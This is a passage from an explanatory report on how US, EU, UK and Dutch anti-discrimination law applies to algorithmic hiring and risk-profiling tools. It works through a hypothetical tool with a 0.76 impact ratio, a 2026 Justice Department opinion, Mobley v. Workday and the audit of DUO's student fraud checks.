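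The Supreme Court made these claims harder to win in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989). Workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery had shown that the cannery jobs went mostly to non-white people and the other jobs mostly to white people. The Court wanted them to identify the particular practice responsible. It also ruled that the workers had to persuade the court that the employer's justification was inadequate, when the employer need only produce some evidence for it. Congress overrode the ruling on justification in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII, but it left the need to identify a practice in place. A claim now has three steps:

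1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

### The 0.76 ratio at each step

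The applicant is in a strong position at the disparity step because the ratio is below four-fifths and, with 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap is statistically significant. If the same ratio came from only 50 applicants in each group, a court would probably want more evidence. The 0.8 threshold does not appear in Title VII. An employer with a ratio of 0.85 and a very large number of applicants could still face a claim, and an employer with a ratio of 0.76 may have a complete defence.

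The applicant must also identify which practice causes the gap. If the employer checks for a diploma, then scores a personality test, then ranks the remaining applicants, the applicant has to find out which stage is responsible. The 1991 statute makes an exception when the elements of the process can't be separated for analysis, and the court may then treat the whole process as one practice. This exception probably applies to a model that blends hundreds of inputs into one score.

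The employer will answer that its tool selects 80 per cent of the qualified people in both groups. That argument belongs to the next step, because who counts as qualified may depend on the requirement that the applicant is challenging. Under Duke Power's definition, for example, anyone who did not meet its conditions was unqualified.

The employer in the example has a respectable case for business necessity, because 73 per cent of the people the tool selects are qualified (640 of 880), compared with 40 per cent of all applicants (800 of 2,000). The 1978 guidelines accept three kinds of proof that a selection procedure is valid: data showing that results predict performance at work, evidence that the test's content is representative of the job, or evidence that it measures a trait the job requires. A learned model usually needs the first kind, but such data are weak evidence if supervisors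 underrated group B in the performance records. A vendor like pymetrics would have to show that people who play its games the way current staff do also work well.

Suppose the applicant's expert produces an alternative by dropping one input, commuting time, and retraining the model. The new version selects just as many qualified people from each group, but 40 fewer unqualified people from group A and 10 fewer from group B. It therefore selects 460 people from group A and 370 from group B, and the ratio rises to just over 0.80. The shortlist improves and the gap narrows, so the employer would find it hard to justify refusing the new version. A closer case would be a version that raises the ratio to 0.90 but lowers the share of qualified people on the shortlist from 73 to 71 per cent. The statute does not specify how much accuracy, if any, an employer must give up.

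Few applicants could run that experiment, because they have neither the model nor its training data. Chien and colleagues put the search for an equally accurate but less discriminatory algorithm first among the problems where investigators need researchers' help. Employers and vendors can search for one much more easily. An auditor should ask them how many versions they trained, what ratio and accuracy each had, and why they chose the one in use. The auditor should then test any promising alternative on fresh data, since the best of fifty versions will look good partly by luck.

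The call centre's tool has a lower ratio, 0.5 between older and younger applicants, which is stronger evidence of bias, but an older applicant may have a weaker case. Age claims fall under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Supreme Court extended disparate impact to that statute in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In 2016 and 2019, two federal appeals courts also held that only existing employees, not applicants, can bring disparate impact claims under the Act.

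### Why good intentions and stated values are no defence

Under *Griggs*, good intentions are not a defence to disparate impact. The Court accepted the finding that Duke Power meant no harm, but held that this did not excuse procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for a group.

None of the three steps depends on what the employer believed or announced. An employer that says "We do not use race" denies one form of disparate treatment but does not answer a claim of disparate impact. Promising "an equal chance for every qualified applicant" helps the employer only if its definition of "qualified" fits the job, which it would have to prove even if it had never made the promise.

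A stated value can also be used against the organisation. If an employer promises to hire more women, a rejected man may cite the promise as evidence that he was turned down because of his sex. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard than other plaintiffs when they claim disparate treatment. The gaps in favour of Black and female candidates that Karvonen and Marks found in language models could therefore expose an employer to claims from white and male candidates.

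### When correcting a bias is itself discrimination

An employer that finds a ratio of 0.76 may want to fix it immediately. New Haven, Connecticut, tried something similar after its promotion exams for firefighters. Black and Hispanic candidates passed at roughly half the rate of white candidates, well below four-fifths. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and firefighters who had done well sued.

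In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may discard results for that reason only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The low ratio was not enough, because the city lacked strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. An employer that breaches the four-fifths rule therefore has good reason to investigate, but the breach alone does not entitle it to change the results.

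Some technical repairs are riskier still. One standard way to equalise true positive rates, which Hardt and colleagues describe, is to give each group its own cut-off score. But the 1991 statute forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A developer who applied this method to a hiring test in the United States might therefore break the law, even if the test satisfied the fairness metric.

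Redesigning a tool before using it is much safer. The majority in *Ricci* accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Dropping commuting time from the model fits that description, since the new version applies the same rule to everybody. The employer should make the change before it knows who would be selected or rejected, and should record why the input was unnecessary.

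Chien and colleagues describe two principles behind this area of law. Under anti-classification, any difference in treatment based on a protected characteristic is wrong. Under anti-subordination, the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that means taking group membership into account. *Ricci* is easier to explain by anti-classification and *Griggs* by anti-subordination, and Congress has never chosen between the two principles. The federal government has recently moved a long way towards anti-classification.

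### The Justice Department's three corrections

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" (Clark Hill, *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines*, 2026). It told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional.

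The argument, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), starts from the rule that government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another. If employers can be liable for the effects alone, the Office reasons, they will protect themselves by balancing their workforce by race. To save Title VII from that objection, it would treat disparate impact only as a way to "smoke out" practices that are probably intentional discrimination. This requires three corrections, one for each step:

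| Step | Reading before the opinion | The Office's correction | Effect on the 0.76 tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | A particular practice causes a significant gap | The applicant must prove that the practice caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices | The employer could blame the gap on group B's lower share of qualified applicants |
| Business necessity | The employer proves that the practice is job related and necessary, usually with a validation study | Tests and requirements are presumed job related, and need only be a rational way to serve a valid purpose | The tool probably passes with little evidence |
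| Alternative | Another practice serves the employer's legitimate interests with less impact | The alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, and reasonable doubt favours the employer | The version with 71 per cent qualified fails, while the one with the better shortlist might succeed |

The Justice Department announced that an employer's use of aptitude tests, criminal-background checks or SAT scores does not violate Title VII merely because the results differ between groups. The Office objects in particular to the 1978 guidelines because they require an employer to document 34 "essential" items to show that scores predict performance. The complaint about paperwork is fair, but the burden alone does not make the guidelines unconstitutional.

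The Office is right that the law can push employers towards decisions based on race, as it did in New Haven. But one city's mistake doesn't show how often this happens, and the Supreme Court dealt with it by limiting what employers may do in response to that pressure. The Office bases the idea of "smoking out" intentional discrimination on Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights decision. It also cites a 2015 housing case in which the Court upheld disparate-impact liability but warned that liability for a statistical gap alone would raise serious constitutional questions. The housing case supports a strict test of causation better than it supports a new requirement of probable intent.

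*Griggs* is the hardest precedent for the Office to reconcile with its position, because Duke Power lost despite a finding that it did not intend to discriminate. The Office answers that there was at least a serious risk that it did. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts make the finding look doubtful, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on them.

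The words "equally effective" also have a weaker legal basis than the opinion suggests. The Office adds them in brackets when quoting the 1991 statute and cites *Wards Cove* for them. But Congress told courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. Four justices had already used the phrase in a 1988 opinion, however, so the earlier law was not clearly against it.

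The corrections could also create a legal dilemma for a careful employer. The Office treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Yet it also regards refusing an alternative that has less impact and costs the employer nothing as a sign of discriminatory intent. An employer might therefore face a claim if it drops commuting time to narrow the racial gap, and also if it refuses to. Its best protection is probably to have a reason for the change that is unrelated to race, such as making the shortlist more accurate.

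Two law professors, Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, replied in November 2026. In their abstract, which Legal Theory Blog reprints in *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the Office misdescribes how the three steps work and offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also deny that Title VII requires racial proportionality. The example supports them on that point, because an employer with a ratio of 0.76 can win by showing that its tool selects people who do the job well, and a quota system would not allow that defence. Whether the steps put too much pressure on employers in practice is a factual question, and neither side has much data on it.

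### What binds agencies and what binds courts

The opinion does not change Title VII. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that it is neither a court ruling nor legislation, and binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Kim and Johnson add that courts owe such opinions no special weight. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) confirms that private plaintiffs can still sue under the 1991 statute and that state-law claims survive. Judges may adopt the Office's reasoning, but the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents govern until the Supreme Court does so.

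The four-fifths rule never bound the courts. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) explains that Title VII lets the agency make binding regulations only about procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The rule served to guide enforcement, and employers, vendors and judges found it convenient.

The government now plans to withdraw the guidelines that contain it. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two actions. One would rescind the interpretive parts, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and taking effect in January 2027. The other would end the duty to keep records of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, and must first go out for public comment. By October the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but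 no final rule appears to have followed by early December. The Labor Department has already removed the guidelines from its own rules for federal contractors, effective 26 October, HR Daily Advisor reports.

Employers may regret losing the guidelines, which gave them an accepted method for proving business necessity. Without them, an employer must still prove it but has no official instructions. According to the National Law Review article, courts may continue to treat the old validation principles as persuasive, and the article advises employers to keep their records. Auditors can also keep reporting the impact ratio, as long as they describe 0.8 as a convention, not a legal limit.

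The EEOC has withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers that were sued could plead good-faith reliance on those guidelines, but DirectEmployers (2026) warns that this defence is not available for anything they do after the withdrawal. FindLaw reports that a group of former labour officials, including five former EEOC commissioners, replied that the Supreme Court has not overturned the decisions that allowed some affirmative action plans. An employer that corrects a bias by giving preference to one group therefore runs a greater risk than it did a year ago, even though the precedents are the same.

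Enforcement has changed more than the law. HR Dive mentions an effort by the EEOC to close its disparate-impact cases administratively. This matters for algorithms because an applicant sees only their own rejection, while an agency can demand records on thousands of applicants. Without the agency, applicants have to get those records through private lawsuits, which are slow and expensive.

### Mobley v. Workday

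The best-known of those lawsuits is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that employers using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes. Other plaintiffs have since joined him, and the case now includes claims of discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability.

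Mobley is suing the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers that turned him down. Title VII and the related statutes mainly regulate employers, but they define an employer to include its agents. Mobley argues that Workday is liable as the employers' agent because they had it screen and reject applicants, which their own staff used to do. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the case to continue on this theory but rejected an argument that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, she let the age claims proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join.

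The vendor theory suits cases of systemic rejection like those at pymetrics, because a claim against one employer addresses only part of the harm. But holding the vendor liable would not release the employers from liability, since a company remains responsible for the selection methods it uses.

On 22 June 2026, Lin ruled on another attempt by Workday to have claims dismissed. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the company argued California's anti-discrimination laws did not apply to applicants outside the state who wanted jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that she had earlier called the company's position "odd" and said it would expose Workday to the laws of all fifty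 states and other countries.

Lin also allowed a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act to proceed. It alleges that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

No court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. When a judge refuses to dismiss a claim, she decides only that the alleged facts would amount to a violation if they were true. The plaintiffs still have to prove them, and Workday denies wrongdoing. Sellers also reports that, according to court filings, Workday's software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period the case covers. That figure indicates how many people the case could affect, but it isn't evidence of bias because it doesn't show who was rejected or why.

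Workday's denial contains two stated values that an auditor would test. The company told Sellers that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", and that its testing confirms that its tools do not harm protected groups. The first claim is about inputs and is hard to assess. For example, an employer may consider a gap in employment history relevant to a job, but for someone who spent a year in hospital, the gap results from a disability. The second claim is about outcomes, and the company could support it by publishing impact ratios for each job.

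### State laws

While the federal government withdraws, several states have written algorithms into their discrimination laws. Since 1 October 2025, regulations under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act have expressly covered "automated-decision systems" in employment. An employer may not use a system that discriminates, whether through disparate treatment or disparate impact. It must keep the system's data for four years, and a court may consider whether anyone tested the system for bias, how good the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An audit can therefore help an employer's defense, but one that found a ratio of 0.76 may hurt it if the employer did nothing about the result.

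California's separate privacy regulations are due to apply to automated hiring decisions from 1 January 2027. Covered businesses will have to tell people before using automated technology for significant decisions about them, explain on request how it was used, and in many cases let them opt out.

Under an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026, employers may not use artificial intelligence in hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the *effect* of discriminating against a protected group. They also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and they must tell people that they are using AI for these purposes. A Texas law that took effect on the same day instead forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The same ratio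 could therefore support a claim under the Illinois statute but be insufficient under the Texas one.

Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024. Chien and colleagues describe it as requiring developers and users of certain AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. An employer could then be at fault for failing to look for a bias, as well as for the bias itself. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate a narrower replacement, so an auditor in Colorado should check which version is in force.

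An employer that recruits across the country has to meet all of these rules, as well as New York City's audit requirement. According to the National Law Review article on the EEOC's agenda, the most demanding jurisdiction increasingly sets the practical minimum. For the tool with the 0.76 ratio, the employer would need a record of the ratio for each job, evidence that the tool predicts good work, and a list of the alternatives the employer tried, even if no federal agency ever asks for them.

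## When European and UK law treats a bias as discrimination

Suppose the employer with the 0.76 ratio also uses its tool to recruit in Amsterdam and Manchester. In Amsterdam it must follow the Dutch statutes that implement the EU's equal treatment directives. In Manchester it must follow the Equality Act 2010, which resembles EU law because the UK was a member state when it passed the Act. Direct and indirect discrimination have American counterparts, but *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) warns against treating them as equivalent, and a model built to comply with US law may break UK law.

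### The two tests and the burden of proof

Sargeant and Magnusson explain that to prove direct discrimination, a British claimant must show that the less favourable treatment would not have happened "but for" the protected characteristic. The claimant may compare the treatment with that of a real or hypothetical person. The employer's intention is irrelevant. Apart from the statutory exceptions, an employer can justify direct discrimination only if it concerns age.

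A neutral rule counts as indirect discrimination only if it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a "particular disadvantage". Even then, the organisation can defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The claimant first has to prove facts from which a court could infer discrimination. The burden of proof then moves to the organisation, which loses if it can't give an adequate explanation. This rule can help people who face an opaque system. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees in Denmark could not work out how their employer set individual pay. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if women earned less on average than men across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system did not discriminate.

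The claimant still needs those averages, but *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* points out that rejected people can rarely see them. In *Meister* (2012), the EU court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against it.

### The 0.76 ratio in Amsterdam and Manchester

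Neither European nor UK law has an equivalent of the four-fifths rule. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites an easy case about Spanish pensions, in which a rule disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80 per cent of whom were women. *Seymour-Smith* was much closer. British employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met that requirement. The ratio of 0.89 would pass the four-fifths rule. The EU court doubted that the gap was large enough by itself, but said that a smaller gap could suffice if it persisted for years. In 2000 a majority of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that this gap had persisted long enough to suffice, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

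With a ratio of 0.76 among 2,000 applicants, the employer would therefore probably have to justify its tool. The applicants would not have to explain the gap. In *Essop* (2017), ethnic minority candidates passed a Home Office promotion test at about 40 per cent of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the candidates only had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage. It also held that the cause could lie outside the employer's control. The US Justice Department's proposed rule on causation is almost the opposite.

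The employer wants to hire people who can do the job, which is a legitimate aim. It is harder to decide whether the employer could achieve that aim with less disadvantage to group B.

| Question | United States, before the Justice Department's corrections | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| How large must the gap be? | No statutory threshold, but agencies used 0.8 as a guide | No threshold, and a small gap may suffice if it persists |
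| Who has to deal with alternatives? | The applicant must show that a less discriminatory one exists and the employer refuses it | The employer must show that its own practice is proportionate |
| Does cost count? | Yes, when comparing alternatives | Yes, but saving money cannot be the only justification |
| Can rejected older applicants challenge a neutral rule? | Two federal appeals courts have said no | Yes |

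The answers could differ for the alternative version of the tool that raises the ratio to 0.90 but lowers the qualified share of the shortlist from 73 to 71 per cent. A shortlist of 880 people would then include about 15 more unqualified candidates and about 37 more people from group B. In Manchester, the employer, not the applicant, would have to explain why avoiding 15 wasted interviews justifies the larger gap. The employer might succeed if each interview is long and expensive, but would struggle if it had never looked for an alternative.

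The call centre's diploma requirement is also easier to challenge in Europe. In *Homer* (2012), a British police force reserved its top grade for legal advisers with law degrees. One adviser was too close to retirement to finish a degree in time to benefit. The Supreme Court accepted that the rule put people of his age at a particular disadvantage, and sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether the rule was justified. An older applicant could use the same reasoning against a diploma that colleges introduced only fifteen years ago.

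### When a model learns a proxy

The employer would lose the defence of justification if its tool discriminated directly, which is likely when a protected characteristic is an input. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender whose scoring system used sex, native language, age and place of residence. The lender had refused credit to a man who would have received it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Basing the scores on statistics about other people's repayments did not make them lawful.

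Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that existing law already treats the use of some learned proxies as direct discrimination. Most lawyers, however, have assumed that a model can discriminate only indirectly if its inputs don't include protected characteristics.

Their argument starts from cases about criteria that are inseparable from a protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. Since that age was 60 for women and 65 for men, a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though the council only wanted to help pensioners. Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool reportedly marked down graduates of two women's colleges. That criterion hardly affected men, so it is more like the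 pension age than a neutral rule. A model might also combine many seemingly neutral inputs into an internal variable that tracks sex just as closely.

A second argument concerns people's reasons for their decisions. A manager who rejects women because of an unconscious prejudice discriminates directly. Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that if a model learns from that manager's decisions, it may be wrong to call its output neutral.

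British courts have made both arguments hard to extend. In *Lee v Ashers* (2018), a bakery refused to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. The Supreme Court found no direct discrimination by sexual orientation, because people of any orientation might support gay marriage and the bakery would have refused them all. Most proxies that models learn are linked at least as loosely to a protected characteristic. In *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that a manager who innocently relies on a colleague's prejudiced report does not discriminate directly. An employer could make the same argument about relying on a model trained on other people's past decisions.

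The EU court has been more flexible. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian power company put its electricity meters about six metres up in a mainly Roma district but within reach elsewhere. A non-Roma shopkeeper complained. The court held that this could be direct discrimination if the company acted for reasons related to ethnic origin, even though the policy also affected residents who were not Roma.

The argument is therefore persuasive for a proxy that picks out almost only members of one group, but weak for a loose correlation such as commuting time. Extending it to every correlation would also remove the defence of justification from nearly all predictive models. If an auditor's paired test shows that a tool's decision changes when only the name on a CV changes, as happened with the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested, a British claimant has good evidence that the result would have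 been different but for race or sex, and the employer should not count on being able to justify the decision.

The Dutch equality body, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, applied the distinction in 2023 to Breeze, a dating app. Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm, which learned from users' likes, was giving people of non-Dutch origin less exposure. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024), the Institute first checked for direct discrimination, then found indirect discrimination. It did not treat the algorithm as directly discriminatory, even though the users' preferences may have been openly racial. Breeze itself had asked whether it could correct the bias, and the Institute concluded that Breeze had to prevent the discrimination. The Institute's opinions do not bind courts, but it would be more receptive to an employer that wants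 to repair a biased tool than the US Supreme Court was to New Haven.

### Why a formula cannot decide the case

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that developers cannot build the European legal test into software. Judges decide in each case which group is disadvantaged, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and what evidence to accept. They have often relied on common sense instead of statistics, and phrases such as "considerably more" have no fixed numerical meaning. This flexibility lets courts respond to new kinds of inequality, but it leaves developers without a rule to program. A court may rule against a system that satisfies a fairness metric, or accept one that fails it, because no metric measures legitimacy or proportionality.

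Wachter and colleagues propose a standard statistic for judges to interpret, *conditional demographic disparity*. It starts from the make-up of the people who win and lose:

disparity = group's share of those refused − group's share of those selected

The tool refuses 1,120 people, of whom 620 (55.4 per cent) are from group B. It selects 880, of whom 380 (43.2 per cent) are from group B. The disparity is 12.2 percentage points. The auditor then repeats the calculation within each subset of people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as being qualified, and averages the results, weighting each by the size of its subset.

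Group B makes up 37.5 per cent of the qualified people the tool selects and the same share of those it refuses. Among the unqualified, both figures are 58.3 per cent. The conditional disparity is therefore zero, but the court must still decide whether to accept the employer's definition of "qualified". A judge who accepts it would see no gap left to explain, while one who thinks the definition itself shuts out group B would look at the 12.2-point gap.

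This measure also understates harm to small groups. If the 1,120 refusals included all 20 members of a minority, that group's disparity would be only 1.8 points. An auditor should therefore report selection rates as well.

Sargeant and Magnusson approach UK law through decision theory. An employer wants to choose the action with the best expected result, but it doesn't know each applicant's true probability of doing the job well. It has only a model's estimate, so each prediction contains an error:

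*ε* = estimated probability − true probability

They propose *conditional estimation parity*, which requires the average error to be the same for every protected group among people with the same legitimate characteristics:

E[*ε* | protected group, legitimate characteristics] = E[*ε* | legitimate characteristics]

Suppose applicants with a certain work history have a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, whichever group they belong to. If the tool estimates 60 per cent for group A and 50 per cent for group B, it breaks the condition because it underrates group B. If the true chances were 60 and 50 per cent, the same estimates would meet the condition. Sargeant and Magnusson think that a true difference may sometimes be defensible, but that the modeller is responsible for estimation errors. They add that forcing equal predictions where a true difference exists could harm the protected group.

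This distinguishes a model that makes inaccurate predictions about people from one whose predictions reflect a real difference, which conditional demographic disparity cannot do. But nobody observes true probabilities, so the error has to be estimated from performance records, and the estimate is only as reliable as those records.

Accuracy is also a weaker defence than the theory may suggest. Sargeant and Magnusson cite rules that let insurers rely on sound actuarial data, but legislators wrote those rules as exceptions. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU court struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even if the statistics were accurate. Sargeant and Magnusson's framework is most useful for indirect discrimination, where the organisation must justify a neutral criterion and evidence about errors bears directly on whether using it is proportionate.

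### How auditors measured the bias in DUO's fraud checks

DUO's checks on Dutch students with a grant for living away from home show how these tests work with real numbers. From 2012 to 2023, the agency gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those living close to their parents scored higher. Staff then worked down the list and chose whom to visit.

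In 2023 journalists reported that a group of lawyers had represented 376 students in disputes with DUO and that 367 of them had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that DUO hired to investigate. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample, so the figure justified an inquiry but could not show how large the bias was. According to a ministerial letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, DUO replied that its algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, which was true.

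DUO held no data on students' origins, so the accountancy firm PwC used the make-up of their neighbourhoods as a stand-in. It found that students in areas with many residents of migrant background had probably faced more checks. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, later linked DUO's files to records of where students and their parents were born, and released only group totals. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows the students who held the grant in February 2014 through each stage. "Non-European background" means the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

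| Stage | Share with a non-European background | Their chance compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|---|
| All 248,650 grant holders | 22.0% | |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 36.0% | 2.0 times |
| Selected by staff for a check (2,810 students) | 63.2% | 6.2 times |
| Visited, with no misuse found | | 3.0 times |

Of the students staff did not select, 21.5 per cent had a non-European background. By Wachter and colleagues' measure, the disparity is about 42 percentage points. A disparity remains among students with similar risk ratings. Among those rated high risk, students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin.

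Two of the three criteria, level of education and distance from parents, explain the profile's share of the gap. Students with a non-European background made up 63.3 per cent of those in the lowest levels of vocational education and 13.2 per cent of those at university. They made up 42.1 per cent of students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1 per cent of those living more than 50 kilometres away. They also tended to be older, and being young counted against a student in the profile, so removing the age criterion alone would probably have widened the gap.

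The instructions to staff excluded student houses from visits and counted distance from the parents' home a second time. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but its study did not cover the causes of the bias at this stage, so it remains unclear whether some of the selection was direct discrimination.

The 2019 results show why auditing only the algorithm isn't enough. That year, the profile rated students with a non-European background high risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin (0.9 times the rate). Many of them had parents whose address DUO didn't know, and the system put such students in an "unknown" category. Staff still selected students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

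Algorithm Audit could not determine whether these students misused the grant more, because it could not separate misuse from the effects of heavier checking and the random samples were too small. DUO might have argued that they did. The 2014 ratios of 6.2 and 3.0 imply that a check on one of them was about half as likely to end in a visit that found nothing wrong. By the hit-rate test used in policing, that would even suggest that DUO was checking them too little. But Algorithm Audit also could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased.

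### Why the minister called it indirect discrimination

In March 2024 the education minister concluded in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), that DUO had discriminated indirectly. According to the letter, the investigations did not establish direct discrimination because the selection model had never included data about origin. The criteria looked neutral but gave some groups a disproportionate chance of a home visit.

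Preventing misuse is a legitimate aim, and the minister still wants to target checks by risk, but DUO's method was flawed. Nobody documented why DUO chose these criteria or properly evaluated them afterwards. Random samples from 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education. Vocational students who lived near their parents were thus disadvantaged by a criterion that did not predict misuse among them.

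The minister reached this conclusion before the figures on students' origins existed. When the figures arrived in May, Ministerie van OCW told parliament that the distortion looked even stronger than PwC's work had suggested. Computable reports that the data protection authority also found no justification for the criteria and, in November 2024, ruled that DUO's use of the data was unlawful.

DUO made about 26,800 home visits between 2012 and 2023 and found misuse in roughly a third of them. Holstege and colleagues report that DUO scored more than 350,000 students and that the government's compensation plan amounts to 61 million euros. DUO could have avoided most of this if it had tested its three criteria on a random sample in the first year.

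### Groups that the law does not name

The DUO case became a discrimination case because the disadvantaged students shared an origin. In its written answers to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the government accepted that type of education was not a justified reason for checking students, but noted that it is not a protected ground under the Dutch equal treatment act. A vocational student of Dutch origin who was harmed by the same criterion therefore did not have the same claim.

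The EU directives protect sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, most of them only in certain areas of life. The Equality Act protects a closed list of nine characteristics. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender that rejects people with Android phones. The phone may be a proxy for low income, but UK law does not protect people from discrimination for being poor.

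Machine learning widens this gap because a model can sort people into groups that nobody has named. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Sandra Wachter discusses groups such as dog owners and sad teenagers, and others defined by signals that mean nothing to their members. Members of such a group can't organise, or even know that they belong to it. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of protected grounds that ends with "other status", but it mainly binds public authorities and applies only where another Convention right is involved.

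A closed list of protected characteristics can still cover a group it does not name if that group overlaps with a protected one. European AI Fund's *Interview with Algorithm Audit* mentions advice against using SIM card type or postcode in risk profiles, because both serve as proxies for ethnicity. Someone has to discover the overlap first. Holstege and colleagues tested a way to start looking for it without data on ethnicity. Their software repeatedly divides people into clusters to find those that a system treats differently, then checks the differences on data it did not use to find them.

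They applied it to 214,599 students from DUO's 2014 data. In one of the three resulting clusters, the profile had classed 50 per cent of students as high risk, compared with 19 and 3 per cent in the other two. That cluster contained many vocational students and students living near their parents. Based on the statistics office's totals, an estimated 41 per cent of its members had a non-European background, compared with 17 and 10 per cent in the other clusters.

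The method is useful for screening, but this was an easy test of it. The software grouped students by the same three criteria that the profile used to score them, so the clusters were likely to reflect the profile's own logic. Most students in the worst-treated cluster also did not have a non-European background. Without the totals from Statistics Netherlands, an auditor could have used the cluster to decide where to look, but not to establish a link to a protected characteristic.

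### A public body's duty to check

DUO never checked its profile for bias. In Great Britain, such a failure can be unlawful even if nobody proves discrimination, because section 149 of the Equality Act requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination.

The Court of Appeal applied this duty to an algorithm in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). The police had scanned faces in public places in Cardiff and compared them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued that facial recognition can make more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities. The court had no clear evidence that this software did, but it ruled against the police because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out, either themselves or through independent testing.

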